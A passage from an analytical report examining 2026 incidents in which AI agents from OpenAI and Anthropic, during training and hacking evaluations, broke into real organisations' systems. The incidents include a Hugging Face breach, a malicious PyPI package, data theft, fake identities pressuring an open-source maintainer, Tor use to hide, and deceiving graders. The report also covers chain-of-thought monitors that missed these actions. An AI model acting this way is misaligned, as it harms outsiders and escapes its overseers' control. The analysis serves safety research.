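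Even perfect transcripts would not show whether the chain of thought reflects what caused the behaviour. But there is further evidence that the agents did not write it for show. They discussed cheating openly, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read every word, and OpenAI describes them as "highly explicit" about their attempts to deceive the graders. Wijk and colleagues are not sure why the agents worried so much less about their recorded thoughts than about their recorded actions. One possibility they suggest is that training had taught the agents that scorers do not read their thoughts.

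A frank explanation can still be wrong. The agent that wrote "task impossible, peers doing it" may have continued for those reasons, or it may have been going to continue anyway and come up with the reasons along the way. People do this too, for example when they decide to buy an expensive coat and then think of a reason why the old one won't last the winter.

An agent's written reasoning is better evidence of what caused its behavior when the agent also changed course, as did the one that stayed out of the attack and the one that dropped its email. When an agent noted that the attack was out of scope and carried on, the note shows that it represented the limit somewhere in its working, but its stated excuse may not have affected what it did. Researchers could test the excuse by rerunning a copy of the agent from that point after telling it that its task was possible after all, or that its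 peers had stopped, much as Anthropic did with its own models. Wijk and colleagues could not do this because they had no access to the main model.

An agent's omissions are even harder to interpret. The agents wrote in shorthand, and Wijk and colleagues were unsure what parts of several passages meant. An agent that never mentioned Hugging Face's staff may still have taken them into account. This weakens any conclusion that the agents failed to foresee something. It has less effect on the conclusion that some of them recognised the limit, because that rests on what they wrote.

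OpenAI claims that the system it now uses to monitor chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If that is right, the reasoning was informative enough to predict trouble, whether or not it gave the true causes of the agents' actions. However, OpenAI is making this claim in hindsight, and later models may reveal less in their chains of thought, as GPT-6 Astra already seems to.

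### Persistence, peers and rival explanations

OpenAI attributes the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, a model that kept working for a very long time, and messages from peers that drew agents away from their goal.

The evidence for persistence is good. Agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they reasoned. When OpenAI reviewed the model's training, it also found cases in which overstepping had earned a reward. In one, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the interface gave it no way to set the time. The agent discovered it could take full control of the machine, changed the time and got the reward. This kind of probing became more common over the course of one of the training runs that contributed to the model.

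Rewards like these could make a model give less weight to limits when it was stuck, even if it still knew them, which is roughly what the agents' remarks suggest. Acemoglu's reading, that narrow training targets produce capable systems that are bad at restraining themselves, fits this part of OpenAI's findings well. It fits less well with the holds and vetoes, which show that the agents could stop when another agent asked them to.

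Peers clearly affected the scale of the attack, but they did not start the behaviour. On 8 May, before the agents had any message board, a single agent that could not open the files it needed for a spreadsheet task tried to break through OpenAI's controls to reach the internet. In July, peers added working credentials, tested methods and a ready-made project to join. They may also have supplied the goal. Only 21 of the 100 agents in the table mentioned helping others, but the 97 that wanted to know about the scorer may have picked up that interest from the message board.

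It is doubtful that the combination is rare, as OpenAI says. OpenAI concedes in its report that, at the scale of its training, it is difficult to make sure that every task can be solved as intended. It trains models to persist because customers have long and difficult problems, and it trains them to work with other agents. These conditions also tend to produce one another, since an agent that cannot solve its task and will not stop is likely to look for help.

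OpenAI also says that its usual safeguards were missing. In preliminary experiments after the attack, it gave a model the software and standing instructions it uses for customers, which encourage staying within bounds. The model's tendency to break into systems outside its scope fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI does not name the model, and the software may have contributed to the drop as well as the instructions. Still, if the instructions account for much of the drop, the model must have been able to tell what was out of bounds. The July agents ignored an instruction about scope, but that instruction was a rule about which answers count, and a general instruction not to do harm may influence a model more.

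More charitably, the agents may have deferred to the board as an authority. Wijk and colleagues note that agents may have taken requests from other agents as instructions, and one OpenAI researcher told them that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases. One agent that had promised to risk its own task wrote, "We should obey collective." If so, the agents respected authority but misjudged who legitimately had it. This probably explains some of what happened once agents were on the board. It is a less convincing explanation of why they joined the attack, because only 25 of the 100 agents in the table cited an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and the other 75 apparently joined without an order.

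## Intrusions in which the model may have taken a real target for a test

The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote little to suggest that they thought the company was simulated. But Anthropic told Claude Mythos 5 at the start of another run that it was in a simulation, and the model described its surroundings that way more than 200 times throughout the run, in which it broke into a real company's database. Mistaking real targets for simulated ones is therefore a serious explanation for several other intrusions in 2026. It explains fairly well how they began, but less well why they continued, because the models came across plenty of evidence that their targets were real.

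### Three break-ins during hacking exercises

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests for models that had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported break-ins at three organisations, in six runs. In each run, a model was looking for a flag in an exercise built by Irregular. In the prompt, Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where it could look. The model did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

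In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success. It then found and attacked a real company with almost the same name. It downloaded the company's users' email addresses, read private data and deleted an account.

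Mythos 5 found a document telling a fictional company's staff to install a software package that did not exist. It decided to publish malicious software under that name on PyPI, the public registry from which most people install Python software, and wait for the company to install it. PyPI required an email address, and the email providers the model tried required a phone number. The model looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number, failed, and then found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. PyPI removed the malicious package within an hour, but fifteen real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all fifteen belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of them leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used these to enter that company's live database.

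The third model was an unreleased research model, about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours, so it searched for the flag elsewhere, scanned roughly 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's systems. It stopped when it identified the company as real.

Irregular also found that OpenAI's models, mistakenly given internet access, broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional company, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Because the same kind of coincidence misled models from two developers, the design of the exercises was probably part of the problem.

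Anthropic concluded in July that its incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Hacking exercises often contain realistic details, so a target's realism is weak evidence that it is real. A model that has been told it cannot reach the internet also has some reason to think that any website it reaches is fake. Anthropic was also encouraged that only the newest of the three models stopped.

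However, the July explanation never fitted Opus 4.7 very well. Anthropic itself reported that the model recognised the system was real in all four runs and did not stop in any of them.

### Why Anthropic changed its mind

In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew much of the July explanation. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about its models' beliefs based solely on what the models said. In July, it had identified all three incidents within a day of starting its review and published six days later. By September, its researchers had rerun the models with edited evidence, interrupted copies of them with questions, and looked for signs of doubt in their activations. They concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and had been reckless, by which they meant willing to keep trying to solve a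 task even when this could lead to harm.

The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Copies of the model that saw its tool outputs one at a time classified 79 per cent of them as coming from real systems, while the original model clearly did so for only about 1 per cent. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because researchers asked the copies directly, whereas the original model did not address whether the systems were real 27 per cent of the time. But even when it did address this, it classified the output as coming from a real system less than 2 per cent of the time.

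Early on, when the model ran into PyPI's protection against automated registration, it wrote that this looked like the real internet. In its next step it wrote that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the organisations that had issued the websites' security certificates, and partly because the date was in 2026. The date was a poor reason, because a model's training text stops before its release, so it should expect to be running in a later year.

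Researchers also paused copies of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had committed to the PyPI plan, it acknowledged that they might in about 88 per cent of answers. This fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and to near zero by the time it published the package, at about action 1,400. The model had seen far more of the real internet by then, so it should have become more doubtful that it was in a test.

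In one of these interviews, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. A researcher asked why it was continuing when it had said it would not do so if the target were real. The model replied that 5 per cent had been "a lazy hedge" and reduced its estimate to 1 or 2 per cent without any new evidence. When researchers challenged admissions like this one, the model switched to claiming complete certainty 56 per cent of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7 per cent of the time.

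The model's stated belief did not much affect its behaviour, either. In reruns, researchers added evidence that the internet was real just before the model committed to the PyPI plan. The share of reruns in which the model said the internet might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model still acted against outside systems in about 45 per cent of them, as before.

The model did stop using the real PyPI when the latest output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet. In 22 per cent of those reruns, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

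A reminder about scope also worked, but only briefly. When researchers told the model to touch only the systems named in its task, it stopped at once in 90 per cent of reruns. When they inserted the same reminder three turns earlier, it stopped in only 40 per cent. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found it in the other two incidents as well. None of the three explanations of reckless intrusions fully explains this effect. The model could recognise a limit and hold back because of it, but the limit's influence weakened within a few steps of the model's own activity.

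The reruns also showed that Anthropic's newest model, a research model, was much less restrained than a single well-behaved transcript had led the company to believe. When researchers restarted the model from the point where it had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about a 43 per cent chance of stopping within a hundred. But Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have gone on indefinitely.

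The research model always backed off when researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real, and never did when they inserted one that the internet was simulated. Its actions depended on which it believed, so mistaking a real target for a test explains much of this model's behavior.

### A mistake about permission

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake, often treating the target as a real company that it had permission to attack. Asked during the attack whether the company was real, it answered yes 89 per cent of the time, and asked whether it was authorised to access the system, it answered yes 75 per cent of the time. It tended to assume that the company had an arrangement with the organisers of the exercise, because the site had the right name and was reachable from the exercise's network.

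The reruns support this. The model acted against the company in about 69 per cent of unedited reruns, and in about 67 per cent when researchers inserted a registration record showing that the business was years old. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23 per cent, nearly all of it reading rather than tampering. A firmer note from the operator reduced the figure to zero.

The model mentioned permission unprompted in only 1.5 per cent of reruns. Yet when researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model always answered that it had no authorisation. The question was rather leading, and language models often agree with whoever is questioning them, but the answer was correct and the model had all the information it needed to reach it before it was asked.

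Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while gathering transcripts for METR. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target by giving it the same network address as another machine. The model recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to end it, but another misconfiguration made the command fail. It tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a machine belonging to somebody outside the exercise and read one person's private information. Anthropic is less worried about this case because the model tried to stop. But the model could have refrained from attacking anyone even though it could not end the exercise, and it considered that its target might be an unrelated third party in only 1 per cent of its reasoning.

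| Model | How it described its target | How the attack ended | What restrained it in reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | It ran out of tokens | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | The target stopped responding | Signs that it lacked permission |
| Unreleased research model | Simulated, and later real | It stopped on its own | Stating in its reasoning that the target was real |
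| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | The session timed out | Unambiguous proof, or a very recent reminder of scope |

The research model might have behaved better if it had been able to quit. When researchers told the model it could end a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its target. Much of the apparent determination in these transcripts may have come from exercises that gave the model no acceptable way to fail.

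All of these findings come from Anthropic, which made the models and relied heavily on AI systems to classify the models' answers. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. But the September assessment is harsher on the models than the July one, so a wish to protect the company does not explain the change. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks, with access to staff and further transcripts. METR had published no findings from it by late October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published that month, is a short review based solely on an earlier Anthropic report, so it cannot serve as a check on the incidents.

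### AISI's tests on the open internet

Mythos 5 attacked outsiders again in late July, during tests in which AISI had deliberately turned on internet access so that agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges, with the developers' hacking filters switched off. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, in a single run.

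Mythos 5 therefore overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent, and Sol in 1 of its 35, or 3 per cent. But these were not entirely separate decisions. One agent carried out most of the activity and left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

That agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and created several false identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run something harmful. AISI found no evidence that any real harm resulted.

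Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this sort of conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. AISI similarly thinks the agent deceived people because deception seemed useful for solving the challenge. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it had to go beyond its scope to succeed. But in other runs, agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

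AISI wrote in August that it could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and that its analysis so far gave "a mixed picture". AISI had not told the agent to keep away from outsiders or avoid social engineering. But the agent had less reason than Anthropic's models to think the internet was fake, because it had been given internet access.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) reports that when AISI put Mythos 5 into simulated copies of the test, the model frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

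The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes one of the experiments, in which researchers gave the model a summary of its work so far, edited to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall. This is a worse result than Anthropic's, where a plain statement that a server was real kept the model off the real PyPI. Timing may explain some of the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the output that the model had just received, while AISI put its statement in a summary of earlier work, where it may have had less effect as the model carried on, as happened with the reminders about scope.

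As in Anthropic's simulated exercises, the model was right that its targets weren't real, so it is hard to tell how it would have treated a person it was sure was real. But being right doesn't excuse the bad arguments or explain why the model would write that an attack would hurt real people and then attack. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model writes that it is in a simulation. This seems sensible because that belief appears to have little effect on what Mythos 5 does.

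Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed AISI's incident from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. Since all four models faced the same misleading situation, something about Mythos 5 made the attack much more likely. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from several companies, so the fault is not unique to Mythos 5.

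### What the agent did to stay anonymous

The agent in AISI's test took steps to hide. It used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. When someone publicly challenged its code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking on a new identity. It plainly expected people to inspect its work and become suspicious.

The deception is weak evidence that the agent thought the reviewers were real people. A simulated reviewer can also reject code, so an agent that wants its code approved has the same reason to deceive the reviewer in either case. The deception is, however, good evidence that the agent could model a suspicious reader.

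The agent's use of Tor also shows less foresight than it might suggest. AISI says the agent used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, and The Record reports that it used anonymisation tools to get past bot detection. Tor solved that problem but also set off the alarm at AISI that exposed the whole operation. Security teams commonly treat unexpected Tor traffic as suspicious, and an agent with this much technical knowledge could have predicted that. Like the agents in the Hugging Face attack, it paid close attention to whatever was blocking its next step and much less to the people who could shut it down.

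According to Anthropic, the same model did not try to conceal what it had done in the PyPI incident. Perhaps it had no need to, because the plan relied on automatic installation, with no human reviewer to get past. If so, the model concealed its actions only when hiding would help with the task, and the concealment wasn't a sign of guilt.

### Ordinary tasks

An instruction not to attack people is unusually confusing in a hacking exercise, so it would help to know whether models behave the same way when nobody has asked them to break into anything. Some evidence from tasks with no fictional enemy suggests that they do. An OpenAI agent working on a spreadsheet tried to force its way onto the internet in May, and an assistant managing a booking cancelled a stranger's place in a fitness class.

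Anthropic has tested this more systematically in simulated software engineering, data engineering and system maintenance. It set tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59 per cent of runs and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70 per cent, while the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 never did. Models can therefore behave this way outside hacking exercises, but the result for Mythos 5.1 shows that a very capable model need not. These settings were also simulated, however, and a model might have noticed.

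Training may have taught the models to assume that they are in a simulation. Much of it takes place on imitation websites and applications, where the assumption is correct. In one training task, Mythos 5 had to buy a ticket and had access only to a colleague's credit card. It noted that using the card without clear permission might be financial misuse, but went ahead, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. Anthropic found this kind of excuse for reckless or dishonest acts in about 0.025 per cent of training episodes. It became less common as training went on, so Anthropic doubts that training consistently rewarded it. Even so, a model trained on thousands of imitation shops and no real ones may need strong evidence before it treats a shop as real.

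Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with some deliberately impossible tasks, on which the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Staff found a version trained without these tasks more usable, and Anthropic released that one. It now says that leaving the tasks out was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour.

### When a false belief is itself bad judgment

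Suppose a foreman is about to demolish a building that the owner has assured him is empty. If he has no reason to doubt this and someone turns out to be inside, he has made a terrible mistake, but his judgment was not at fault. Now suppose he walks through the building first, hears a radio playing, finds a warm cup of tea on the stairs, and decides that the last crew must have left them there. He may sincerely believe that the building is empty, but that does not excuse him, because he should not believe it after what he has seen and heard.

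At first, Mythos 5 had only what it had been told to judge whether its setting was a test. By the time it was searching for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, it had something closer to direct evidence that the setting was real. Anthropic calls the model's assessment of the setting negligent as well as biased, because the model never systematically tested whether the internet it had reached was real.

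How much an agent should check before acting depends on what happens if it is wrong. A demolition foreman who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that someone is inside a building cannot justify going ahead by saying it is probably empty. Malicious software is usually less dangerous than a demolition, but a 5 per cent chance of publishing it to strangers is still far too much risk to take for a test score. So Mythos 5 should have stopped even if 5 per cent had been a fair estimate. Its judgment failed both in how it estimated the risk and in how it acted on that estimate.

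The research model's conduct is easier to defend, because it spent about 50,000 tokens trying to find out whether its internet was real, and some of the evidence was puzzling. A well-known public collection of files was missing, and some replies came back faster than seemed possible over a real connection. But its reading of the evidence was biased. It took 31 per cent of its observations as signs of a real system, while a separate copy of the model took 66 per cent of them that way. After investigating, it could also have decided that a flag wasn't worth the remaining risk.

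According to The Indian Express, AISI found that Mythos 5's bad arguments always concluded that the targets were simulated. Either of two causes would explain this bias, and the finding doesn't show which is responsible. A model trained to finish tasks could be biased toward concluding that nobody can get hurt, because that removes a reason to stop. A model trained in simulations would make the same error even without that pressure, because its earlier targets were all simulated.

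Some of Anthropic's results suggest that Mythos 5 had a motive for believing it was in a simulation. It became more confident when a researcher asked it to justify continuing, which an honest habit of expecting simulations doesn't explain. It was also more willing to admit possible harm in private (27 per cent of the time, up from 13). Anthropic's tools for reading activations found occasional signs that the model represented its surroundings as real while writing that they were fake, but those tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic considers this evidence weak. Most likely, training made the model expect a simulation and the task made it unwilling to give up that belief.

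The excuse was persuasive, whatever its source. An AI monitor that Anthropic uses to look for dangerous behaviour flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50 per cent when it could not. Anthropic's staff had also accepted the same reasoning too readily in July.

If the model mistook a real target for a test because it ignored evidence, it still showed poor judgment, and people who infer a lack of general intelligence from recklessness can fairly cite these incidents. They still have to show that the model lacked the ability to judge well. Copies of Mythos 5 read most of the evidence correctly when they saw it one piece at a time, so the model had the ability but failed to use it in the middle of a long task. Intelligent people also reason badly when a conclusion suits them. Stanovich and West found that students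 wanted to ban a dangerous German car more often than a dangerous American one. A critic could reply that intelligence that fails in long tasks isn't very general, which is a reasonable complaint about a system meant to work alone for days.

The PyPI incident also counts against inferring understanding from skill. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions, got around repeated obstacles and used a leaked password to get into a live database. When it discussed whether any of this was real, it nearly always concluded that it was not.
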